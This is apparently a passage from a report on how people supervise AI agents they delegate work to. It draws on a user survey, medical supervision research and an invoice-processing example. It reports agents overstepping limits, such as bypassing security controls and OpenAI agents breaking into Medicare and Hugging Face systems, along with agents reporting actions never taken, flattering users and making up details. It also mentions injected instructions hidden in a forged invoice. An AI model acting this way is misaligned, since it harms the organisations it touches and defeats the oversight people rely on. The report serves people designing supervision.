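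Participants said whether they had experienced such a failure themselves. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards. This produced 365 sets of ratings, or 14 to 17 for each category.

Of the 73 participants, 45 per cent worked in software engineering and 32 per cent in research, and about two-thirds were between 25 and 34. Most delegated work to agents at least once a day. The researchers chose experienced users because they wanted people who could recall and judge such failures. These users differ from typical office workers, and a finance manager in her first month with agents might notice fewer failures or worry about different ones.

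Before reading any scenarios, participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific account of a delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After the scenarios, at least one rater for every category reported having encountered it. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated flattery or excessive apology were familiar with it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A manager who asks her clerks whether anything has gone wrong with the agents may therefore hear about far fewer failures than if she asks about particular ones by name.

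The Reddit counts were also a poor guide to which failures participants had experienced. Agreeing with the user against the evidence made up 1.4 per cent of the complaints, but 15 of the 17 participants who rated it had experienced it. Exposure of information made up 2.5 per cent, and only 1 of 14 had experienced it. Running on without progress was the top complaint on Reddit, and 11 of 17 had experienced it. Mittal and colleagues found a Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) of 0.03 between the Reddit ranking and the ranking by participants' experience. A value of 1 means two rankings agree completely, −1 means one reverses the other, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

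### Severe failures seemed harder to notice

Across the 23 categories, participants tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (ρ = −0.61, p = 0.002). Bypassing a security control had an average severity of 4.24 out of 5, and exposing information 4.14. Among the less severe failures, misstating which tools are available averaged 1.83, asking needlessly 1.93 and stopping too early 2.35.

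Part of the reason may be that some severe failures are hard to notice. When an agent asks a needless question, the user notices at once and loses a minute, but nothing interrupts the user when an agent fails to ask a question it should have asked. Mittal and colleagues class this failure to ask as severe and hard to notice, along with bypassing security controls, giving subagents unauthorised work or access, and reporting actions never taken. Delegators who wait for problems to become obvious will therefore probably find a disproportionate share of minor ones.

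These ratings are participants' judgements about noticing failures, not measurements of how long they took to find failures planted in their work. In 178 of the 365 sets of ratings, the participant had never encountered the failure and was imagining it. People who had encountered a failure answered differently from people who hadn't. The next table shows the differences in points on the five-point scale, after adjusting for differences between participants and between categories.

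| Compared with people who had met the failure | Severity | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not met it but thought it plausible | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Thought it implausible | +0.84 | −0.34 (not statistically significant) | −0.98 |

People who had experienced a failure found it less serious and easier to notice, and were more willing to delegate again. Experience may teach people to spot failures, but people can also only report the failures they noticed. If an agent invented an amount in a spreadsheet and the user never found out, that user would truthfully say it had never happened to them. The experienced group therefore leaves out everyone whose failure stayed hidden, which makes the failures look easier to notice than they are.

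The same problem affects the figures for how many people had encountered each failure. Participants had more often encountered the categories they rated easier to notice (ρ = 0.46, p = 0.026). Agents may commit those failures more often, or users may miss more of the others. Only 5 of 17 raters had encountered an agent that bypassed a security control, but we can't tell from this how often agents do it.

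Differences in experience may also explain some of the link between severity and noticeability. Most people who rated exposure of information were imagining the failure, and people who imagine a failure tend to rate it as more severe and less noticeable. Based on the table, the gap between the least and most familiar categories could shift average severity by about half a point. Average severity differs by as much as 2.4 points between categories, so familiarity can't explain most of the differences. However, the link is based on small groups of raters, and measuring actual detection times would test it much better.

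### What users did afterwards

Participants also described how they had dealt or would deal with each failure, immediately and in the longer term. Mittal and colleagues sorted the longer-term changes by type, and changing the instructions was the most common, at 36 per cent. Users tended to restrict what the agent could do without asking after failures of autonomy, and to check its output by hand after misrepresentation or deceptive optimisation.

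People who were only imagining a failure more often proposed changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards new instructions and more checking. Mittal and colleagues consider the second group's remedies more pragmatic because those users had already tried them. But agents ignoring explicit instructions was the second most common complaint on Reddit, so an instruction is a poor substitute for withholding permission, at least for steps that nobody can undo.

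One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, examined all its changes, discarded them and redid the fix by hand. They now read every change before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another stopped an agent that was making a design too elaborate, left its work unused and set limits on time and the number of attempts. Both said they would delegate again. One rated the failure as only slightly serious and the other as not at all serious. These ratings evidently leave out much of the repair work, so a low severity score doesn't mean a failure was easy to fix.

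Failures that more participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey had met tended to have less developed research behind them (ρ = −0.46, p = 0.03). To judge how developed the research was, they used AI agents to search for influential papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar signs of an active field. For agents that keep running without making progress, they found no agreed name for the problem and three papers on remedies, none of which studied an agent acting for a user. Only 20 of the 214 items they found dealt with agents acting for users. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that their search was almost certainly incomplete. They also don't argue that the most common failures should always get the most research, since exposure of information was rare in their survey but can do great harm.

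### When developers learned what their own agents had done

Companies that build agents can examine an agent's records far more closely than most customers can, but even they have discovered serious failures late. The table covers two incidents from 2026 for which news reports and official statements give the date of the event and an approximate date of discovery.

| Incident | Date of event | When OpenAI knew | Who noticed |
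|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal without authorisation. | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of past runs |
| OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. | 11–13 July | By about 20 July | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |

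Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline of the Medicare case, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI had started reviewing earlier work because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The review also found activity at three other Australian public bodies. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records.

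Evidence of what the agent had done in June already existed, but OpenAI identified it only after another late discovery gave it a reason to look back. The portal's owner had also missed the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

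The people affected still had to wait after the developer discovered the failure. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, four weeks after recording the incident. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. By then, 12 weeks had passed since the event. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

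*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a July 2026 Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, cites people familiar with the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. They said OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI, and realised that its own technology was responsible only after Hugging Face had described the attack publicly. The two companies first spoke about it on or around 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

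Neither delay proves that OpenAI had no monitoring in place. A monitor can record an event that nobody reads about until later, just as OpenAI's email sat in the agency's inbox for a day and a half. Staff can also see a warning and misjudge it. Satter and colleagues report signs of strange behaviour from OpenAI's models before the attack, though Reuters could not establish whether they were connected to it. OpenAI has since added monitoring. The Straits Times reports that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may find more incidents from that period.

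Both cases in the table come from one company, but other developers' agents have also entered real systems. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to acknowledge such a case in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay before discovery. Quick discoveries may also be under-represented in the news, because a developer that stops an agent within minutes has less to announce, and undiscovered incidents are missing altogether.

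## Deciding how closely to supervise

A delegator who might not notice failures later has to decide before a run which actions someone will inspect, and whether to inspect them before or after the agent takes them. Doctors make the same decision about trainees every day, and they have written scales for it. Researchers have also tested whether closer supervision makes patients safer.

### Supervision levels in medicine

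In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch medical educator, proposed that supervisors should decide task by task what a trainee may do alone. He called the tasks entrustable professional activities. These are units of work, such as admitting a patient or handing over a ward at night, that a supervisor can leave to a trainee who has shown the necessary competence. Entrustment is the decision to let someone do a particular task under a stated, lighter level of supervision. Ten Cate's scale has five levels:

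1. The trainee observes but does not carry out the task.
2. The trainee acts with the supervisor in the room (direct supervision).
3. The trainee acts with the supervisor elsewhere but able to come quickly (indirect supervision).
4. The trainee acts without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others in the task.

A junior doctor may be at level 4 for taking blood and at level 2 for inserting a chest drain.

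The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits the programmes in which American doctors train for a specialty as residents. *SUPERB Safety* notes that the ACGME's July 2011 rules explicitly define levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is with the resident and the patient. Under indirect supervision, she is elsewhere but available to help. Under what the ACGME calls oversight, she reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback. "Oversight" has a broader meaning in "oversight loop", which also covers supervision before and during the work.

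In *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) apply entrustment to AI systems in medical schools. They rank uses of AI by how much damage an unreviewed error would do, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Formatting and summarising are at level 1. Helping a committee identify struggling students is at level 5, which requires local testing, audit trails and a way to appeal. Level 0 lists excluded uses, such as letting an AI system grade or admit students on its own. From level 1 to level 5, a higher number means an error could do more damage, whereas on ten Cate's scale it means more freedom for the trainee.

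### Four levels for an agent

The medical scales translate into four levels for an agent.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does | Closest medical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose only | Drafts or recommends, without access to the tool that would carry out the action | Decides and acts | Observation |
| Act after approval | Prepares an action and waits | Inspects each action before it happens | Direct supervision |
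| Act with prompt review | Acts at once | Inspects every action soon afterwards, while a correction still helps | ACGME oversight of every case |
| Act with sampled review | Acts at once | Inspects a random share of the actions | Unsupervised practice with occasional audits |

The top two rows differ in which tools the agent can use. A propose-only agent has no payment tool, so it cannot release a payment, whatever it concludes. An agent that acts after approval has the tool, so the software must block the tool until someone approves the payment. A written instruction to wait is a weaker barrier, because agents sometimes ignore instructions.

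Two medical chatbots illustrate the middle levels of supervision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the company K Health that interviews patients and suggests treatments, but a clinician must approve every prescription. Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, answers patients immediately. A general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. Alan doesn't let Mo handle high-risk conversations.

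The comparison with trainees is weaker for observation and indirect supervision. A trainee learns by watching, but when an agent only makes proposals, the delegator learns by comparing them with what an experienced person decided. Indirect supervision relies on the resident to phone when something looks wrong, while an agent needs instructions about when to stop and ask, which the next section covers.

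### Four features of the task

Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a delegated task. Four of them bear most directly on the level of supervision:

- Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be.
- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects.
- Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result.
- Uncertainty is how ambiguous the inputs and surroundings are, or how doubtful success is.

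Tomašev and colleagues don't give a formula for combining these features, but a simple cost comparison shows how they interact. On average, checking an action before the agent takes it is worthwhile if

c < p × d × L

Here c is the cost of the check, p is the probability that the action is wrong, and d is the probability that the checker notices the mistake. L is the extra loss from finding it only after the action.

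Suppose a check takes two minutes, 5 per cent of the agent's actions are wrong, and the checker notices four mistakes out of five. If the mistake is booking an invoice under the wrong expense category, correcting it at the end of the month takes ten minutes longer than correcting it now. The check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes. If the mistake is paying the wrong supplier, recovering the money takes three hours of calls and letters, so the same check saves an average of 7.2 minutes.

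The loss from an error (L) is larger when a task is critical or irreversible. When the work is hard to verify, a check costs more (c) or is less likely to catch an error (d). Uncertainty makes the probability of an error (p) higher or harder to estimate. If d is close to zero, as when a checker approves a tidy table of amounts without opening the invoices, the check saves almost nothing, however large the loss. Adding an approval step to a task that nobody can verify therefore gives little protection. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that such tasks need either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. They add that for critical work, the cost of monitoring may make a human worker the cheaper choice.

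Averages are a poor guide when a single mistake could ruin the delegator. A company that would not survive one fraudulent transfer should require approval for large transfers, even if doing so seems to save little on average.

### Levels for the invoice batch

A manager who applies these features to the 400 invoices will end up with different levels for different steps, sometimes for the same subagent.

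| Step | Features that decide the level | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reading clear invoices from known suppliers | The money stays in the company, and a clerk can quickly compare a line with the original | Sampled review, once the subagent has a good record |
| Reading poor scans | Misreading is likelier, and an invented amount looks like a real one | Prompt review of every line against the scan |
| Matching invoices to orders within the agreed tolerance | A program can repeat the comparison, and a clerk can redo a match | Sampled review |
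| Drafting payments | The manager can cancel a draft | Prompt review |
| Releasing payments to known accounts | The company may never get the money back | Act after approval |
| Changing a supplier's bank account | The loss could be total, and a forged invoice can look genuine | Propose only; a clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file |
| Settling a disputed invoice | The right answer depends on judgement and on facts outside the documents | Propose only |

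The levels depend on one another. Sampled review is acceptable for the clear invoices because the manager still inspects the payments before release. If she also began reviewing only a sample of the payments, a supplier could be paid a misread amount that nobody had checked.

The manager also needs something to compare each payment with before she approves it. A release list with only names and amounts would give her little reason to reject anything. She could ask for one that also shows the order and the account on file beside each payment, so that differences stand out.

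*Generative AI Needs a Pilot* (Miura, Takahashi and Kubota, 2026) proposes a similar table for doctors' practices. For each kind of AI output, the table names a reviewer, when the reviewer must call a physician, and a limit that nobody may waive. For example, an advanced practice nurse reviews draft messages to patients and refers any that imply a new diagnosis or treatment. No message goes out without a documented human review, and the AI system can never place an order or issue a prescription. The article is an opinion piece, and Miura and colleagues have not yet tested the table in practice. They warn that reviewing can become invisible work if nobody sets aside time for it.

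The finance manager can add the same three entries to her own table. She might assign a clerk to review the poor scans, require him to send her any amount he can't read, and forbid him to fill in a missing figure from last month's invoice.

### Does closer supervision make patients safer?

The death of Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, made the supervision of American medical residents a public issue. One night in March 1984, she entered a New York hospital, where two residents examined her, consulted her family's doctor and prescribed the painkiller pethidine. She was already taking phenelzine, an antidepressant that can interact dangerously with pethidine. As she became more agitated, the first-year resident, who had dozens of other patients, ordered restraints and another drug by phone. The more senior resident had gone to sleep in a nearby building. By morning Zion's temperature had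 reached about 42 °C, and she died after a cardiac arrest. Many people now attribute her death to the interaction between phenelzine and pethidine.

A state commission led by the physician Bertrand Bell recommended that attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge of patients, be present at all times, and that residents work no more than 80 hours a week or 24 hours at a stretch. New York adopted these recommendations in 1989, and the ACGME set similar limits on hours nationwide in 2003.

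The case is a strong argument for having someone senior see a patient who is getting worse. It is weaker evidence that an attending would have prevented the prescription, because several expert witnesses testified that they had never heard of the interaction. New York also changed supervision and working hours together, so later patient outcomes can't isolate the effect of supervision.

Malpractice claims are also some evidence for closer supervision. Lecture slides published by the American College of Osteopathic Internists cite a review that attributed 54 per cent of claims to inadequate supervision. But such reviews cover only cases that led to a claim, so they leave out patients who did well under equally light supervision.

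Studies with comparison groups are more informative. Jeanne Farnan and colleagues (2012) reviewed 24 of them, published between 1966 and 2010, in fields including surgery, psychiatry and emergency medicine. They concluded that enhancing supervision where some already existed improved patient outcomes or trainees' education. Most of these studies were small or did not assign supervision at random, and they lacked objective measures of supervision. An independent appraisal, *A systematic review* (2013), advises caution for similar reasons and adds that Farnan's team may have missed relevant studies. Evidence on night-time supervision, the issue in the Zion case, was especially limited. According to the ACOI slides, the review included only one study of it, and *SUPERB Safety* describes the effects of supervisors' presence at night as equivocal.

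A randomised trial published in 2018 tested the assumption that more supervision is better for safety and education. Kathleen Finn, who led the trial, told Physician's Weekly that more attendings were joining residents' daily rounds on that assumption. The trial, reported in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018), ran for nine months on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital. Each of 22 attendings worked under two arrangements, in random order. They either joined the residents' work rounds for patients already admitted or stayed away from the rounds but remained available. The analysis covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days. In the table below, interns are first-year residents.

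| Outcome | Attending available | Attending on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Time spent discussing established patients | 202 minutes | 202 minutes |
| Time interns spent speaking | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
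| Attendings who rated the quality of care favourably | 80% | 100% |

The error rate was 15 per cent lower with the attending on rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, from 85.8 to 133.7 errors with standard supervision and from 76.9 to 104.0 with closer supervision, so the trial is compatible with either a useful reduction in errors or none. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarised the trial for colleagues, concludes that an attending's presence on rounds does not improve safety, but the results are too imprecise to show this. He also notes that the trial took place at a single hospital whose programme emphasised residents' autonomy, so other hospitals may get different results.

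The effects on trainees were clearer. Interns spoke less, and both interns and more senior residents felt less autonomous. Every attending rated the quality of care favourably after joining the rounds. Supervisors' impressions are therefore weak evidence that their supervision prevents errors, and the same applies to a manager who feels safer after reading all of an agent's logs.

Attendings were available in both arrangements in Finn's trial, so it can't show what would happen without supervision. It also concerned rounds, where doctors mostly discuss decisions. Supervision may have more effect during a procedure, when a senior doctor can see a mistake happening and take over. *Patient safety culture as perceived by operating room professionals* reports that a review by Snowdon and colleagues associated clinical supervision with lower mortality and fewer complications in surgery, which fits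 that explanation. But the association could also arise if hospitals with more supervision are better in other ways.

*Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility* (Wiedermann, Piccoliori and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 120 sources on doctors who take responsibility for patients early in their training. It concludes that the value of early autonomy depends on structured supervision and organisational support, and that autonomy is neither harmful nor beneficial in itself. This narrative review selected sources for relevance and did not formally score their quality.

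Close supervision can deprive trainees of practice and confidence, but agents don't need practice for a career, and they don't lose confidence when a manager checks their work. Supervising either one still takes the supervisor's time. An attending who spends more than three hours on rounds can't spend those hours elsewhere, and a manager who approves 400 harmless extractions has less attention left for the payments.

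### Physicians reviewing an AI system's work

Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested approval before action with g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews a patient by text chat but must not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient. A separate guardrail agent checks every reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees the transcript, note and draft on one screen. She can edit the note and the draft, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

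The system therefore has two levels of supervision. Its questions go to the patient after only an automatic check, but a physician must approve its medical advice. The physician doesn't have to be online during the interview, so she can review cases whenever she has time.

In the study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers could not give advice, and they wrote the same kinds of documents. Twenty experienced primary care physicians reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had conducted the interview. Another group of physicians then rated both the original work and the versions the reviewers had edited.

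| Outcome | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Independent physicians rated the overall quality favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80% |

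The last row matters most for setting the level of supervision. In g-AMIE's 60 cases, editing improved the quality of the diagnoses in 4, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. Yet the reviewers believed that about 40 per cent of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed clinically significant changes. The independent physicians judged only half of the reviewers' final decisions on g-AMIE's cases favourably, mostly because they thought the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately.

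Vedadi and colleagues offer several reasons why the ratings did not rise. Some reviewers edited for billing or for the patient's understanding, which the raters may not have valued. Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by removing the reasons for a diagnosis. Standards that physicians developed for one another's notes may also be a poor fit for AI-written notes.

The review achieved more than these ratings measure. According to a closer reading of their edits, reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. They also declined to send its message in 4 of the 60 cases, and comparing notes before and after editing can't show how much harm this would have prevented in a real clinic.

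The result suggests that people supervising agents should use approval mainly to stop bad work and correct errors they can demonstrate. Rewriting work on instinct is riskier, particularly if the agent is better at the task than the reviewer. The finance manager should change an amount if the invoice shows a different one, but not just because the amount looks high.

Reviewing took a physician about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so this was not a randomised comparison. Reviewers said in interviews that the work took considerable effort, and some wanted to contact the patient directly, which the screen did not allow.

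Vedadi and colleagues also caution against reading the table as a ranking of people and machines. The study probably underestimates the clinicians, because they had no training in this unusual format and physicians normally give advice during a consultation. It also used simulated patients and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model several generations old by late 2026.

### Changing the level on the record

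A record without failures justifies less supervision only if it is long enough. If an agent fails at a rate p, its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 10 per cent failure rate would complete 30 tasks in a row without a failure only about 4 per cent of the time. Someone who has seen 30 such tasks can treat failure rates above 10 per cent as unlikely, but not rates of 5 or 8 per cent.

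Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the answer is roughly

p = 3/n

This is the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval, so the actual failure rate may be far lower.

| Comparable tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad invoices in a batch of 400 at that rate |
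|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 40 |
| 100 | 3% | 12 |
| 300 | 1% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 |

One failure noticeably raises the upper bound on the failure rate. After one failure in 30 tasks, the bound is about 15 per cent, and getting it down to 1 per cent takes roughly 470 tasks in total, with no further failures.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer would have noticed every failure. If she notices only half, the bound doubles, so 30 apparently clean tasks are compatible with a failure rate of about 20 per cent. The formula assumes independent tasks too, but 30 invoices from one supplier with the same layout are closer to one test repeated 30 times. If the manager reviewed 30 invoices out of 400, they count as 30 tasks, not 400, and only if she picked them at random.

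The manager can put this bound into the earlier comparison. At a 5 per cent failure rate, a two-minute check before a payment saved 7.2 minutes. At 1 per cent it saves only 1.4 minutes, less than the check takes. If the company always got its money back, 300 clean payments would be a reason to move to prompt review. If it sometimes lost the money permanently, the manager would have to include that loss in L, and the approval step might still be worth keeping.

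Lighter supervision also makes the record grow more slowly. A manager who inspects all 400 invoices in a monthly batch has more than 300 results after one month. If she inspects only 5 per cent, she gets 20 results a month and needs 15 months to reach 300. So it makes sense to collect most of the evidence before reducing supervision.

Patil and colleagues caution that an AI system may get worse without warning when its developer updates the model. They advise against expecting a system that did a task well in March to do it at least as well in April, though a supervisor can reasonably expect this of a resident. They recommend recording the date, model, settings and instructions for each use, so that others can trace errors, and repeating the local tests over time.

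A record is therefore evidence about a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and type of task. A new model may misread a layout that the old one handled. A new payment tool may let the agent take actions that the old record doesn't cover. A subagent that has handled 300 domestic invoices without errors has shown little about how it would handle foreign ones, which involve other currencies and tax rules.

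An agent's performance can also decline when nobody has changed the agent. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes how clinical AI systems become less reliable as patients, data and working practices shift. This often happens gradually, so it may not produce an incident that anyone reports. An agent that processes invoices could become less reliable in the same way after a supplier redesigns its form. Some sampling is still needed even after years without a known error.

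After a change of model, the manager can quickly rebuild part of the agent's track record by running the new version on several hundred old invoices with known answers. But old invoices can't test how it handles new suppliers or new tools, so she should go back to supervising those steps more closely until she has fresh results.

### How users change their supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people chose to supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

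Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. In terms of the four levels above, many users moved from approval towards something like prompt review.

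That interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether experienced users caught more errors. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste. People who dislike working with agents probably stop before 750 sessions, which would leave a more trusting group. Users also interrupted for many reasons. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A later section covers people who approve out of habit.

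Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls, such as running a program or sending an email, by customers who build their own agents on its models. Some form of human involvement was present in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent for highly complex ones. Complex work is often harder to verify and less certain to succeed, which are reasons to take more care with it, even if it is not necessarily more dangerous. Anthropic suggests that the share may fall because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

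Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible. If that share is roughly right, a delegator could require approval for every irreversible action and still let the agent take more than 99 per cent of its actions without waiting. The share of irreversible actions would be much higher for an agent whose main job is releasing payments. The estimate is uncertain because Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see every safeguard its customers used or confirm whether some actions were simulated.

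## Briefing the agent on reporting and on when to stop and ask

The level of supervision determines which actions a person will inspect. The agent also needs to know what counts as a good result, what it may access or change, when to report, and when to stop and ask.

### What to agree before work starts

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a delegator should specify roles, resource limits and how often the agent reports progress, as well as inputs and outputs. The delegator and the agent should agree in advance on how the work will be monitored, including whether the agent sends reports or someone inspects the data directly. The delegator also decides how much freedom the agent has, from following a strict specification to breaking up a broad objective and pursuing its own sub-goals.

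The delegator has obligations too. In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, contracts let the party doing the work renegotiate when circumstances change. An invoice subagent has a simpler need. It should be told who will answer its questions and how soon, because an instruction to ask the manager doesn't help when the manager is on holiday.

A brief for the orchestrator in the invoice batch could look like this:

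| Item | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Prepare payments for the 400 invoices in the July folder, ready for my approval by noon on Thursday. |
| Test of success | Every invoice appears exactly once, either as a draft payment or on the list of exceptions. Each draft matches the invoice and the purchase order, with a difference of no more than 2 per cent from the order. |
| Authority | You may read invoices and orders, fill in the table and create drafts. You may not release a payment, change a bank account or settle a dispute. |
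| Resources | Use the order list of 1 July and the supplier file. Stop after four hours of running time. |
| Reports | Report after the first 20 invoices and at the end. Give the numbers drafted, set aside and not started, and a reason for every exception. List any action that failed, even if you found a way round it. |
| Set aside and ask | An amount you can't read, an invoice with no matching order, a difference above 2 per cent, or a possible duplicate. Carry on with the other invoices. |
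| Stop the whole run | More than 20 exceptions in the first 100 invoices, or a saved entry that is missing when you look again. |
| Ask at once | A bank account that differs from the one on file. |
| Answers | I answer questions at 11 and at 3. If I don't answer, leave the invoice unpaid. |

The test of success lets someone other than the agent judge the result. Similarly, Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a programming agent's report can mark its work as ready for verification, but that the work counts as complete only when independent evidence confirms it.

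The last row prevents the agent from treating silence as permission. The limit on running time will probably prompt some questions too, since Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to reach their budget limits often. Costs are hard to estimate in advance for complex work.

When the orchestrator briefs its subagents, it should pass on only the access each one needs. The extraction subagent only needs to read invoices, so it gets no payment tool. If a forged invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a new account, the subagent cannot follow them.

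A brief this long makes sense for 400 payments but not for renaming a file. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, negotiating and verifying can take more effort than the task is worth.

### Splitting a task until someone can check each part

Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which the delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part can be verified with an available check, such as an automated test.

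A manager who delegates "process these invoices" as a single task can check the result only by doing the work again. The manager can instead split it into reading the invoices into a table, matching and drafting. A program can verify the matches by comparing the table with the purchase orders, and the drafts by comparing them with the table. Reading needs another split, because a program can test whether the items on a clear invoice add up to the total, but a clerk has to compare entries from poor scans with the image. No further splitting will produce a test for disputed invoices, so they stay with the manager, much as Tomašev and colleagues have the delegator mark some parts of a task for people.

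The overall result can be wrong even when every subagent does its part correctly. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice by email and by post. The extraction subagent reads both copies correctly, the matching subagent finds the right order for each, and the payment subagent drafts two accurate payments. Each subagent's work passes its check, but the company pays twice. The brief therefore requires every invoice to appear exactly once and treats possible duplicates as exceptions.

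Each split also adds a handover, and in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft test, teams that divided the work did worse than a single agent. A delegator should therefore stop splitting the work once each part can be checked.

### How handovers between agents fail

In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested handovers in a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent could use only its own department's systems and some shared ones, such as email. An agent in human resources could update a personnel case but had to ask a colleague to change an IT record. All 300 tasks involved at least two departments; 200 required changes to company records, and 100 required decisions under finance, legal or procurement policies.

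For the 200 operational tasks, three language models voted on whether each agent had done its part, comparing its actions with a reference solution and with the changes in the databases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most tasks overall, at 62 per cent. The next best of the better-known models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 53 per cent, and GPT-5.4, at 42 per cent. Agents running on the stronger models often had success rates above 80 per cent on their own parts, which means that many failures arose between the agents.

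Some of the operational tasks had three stages. Of these tasks, 77 per cent were correct after the first stage, 61 per cent after the second and 25 per cent after the third. About 40 per cent of the workflows that reached the last stage without an error therefore finished without one. The last stage often combined an email, a calendar entry and one more handover, and it depended on everything before it.

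Yu and colleagues describe three kinds of delegation failure and illustrate them with cases. They don't count how often each kind occurs, so it remains unclear which is the most common.

In the first kind, the agent never hands over the work. One agent running on Qwen3.5-122B had to send an email, create a calendar entry and pass an article to the knowledge-base specialist for updating. It did the first two correctly and then tried to update the article itself, although it lacked the tools.

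In the second, the handover lacks information. An agent asked a colleague to update an article and left the new text out of the request. The colleague rightly asked for the text, but the first agent's process ended without supplying it.

The third is a handover in the wrong order. A developer agent asked a testing agent to change a file on a branch (a separate line of work on the code) that the developer agent had not yet created. The request failed. The developer agent then created the branch but never repeated the request.

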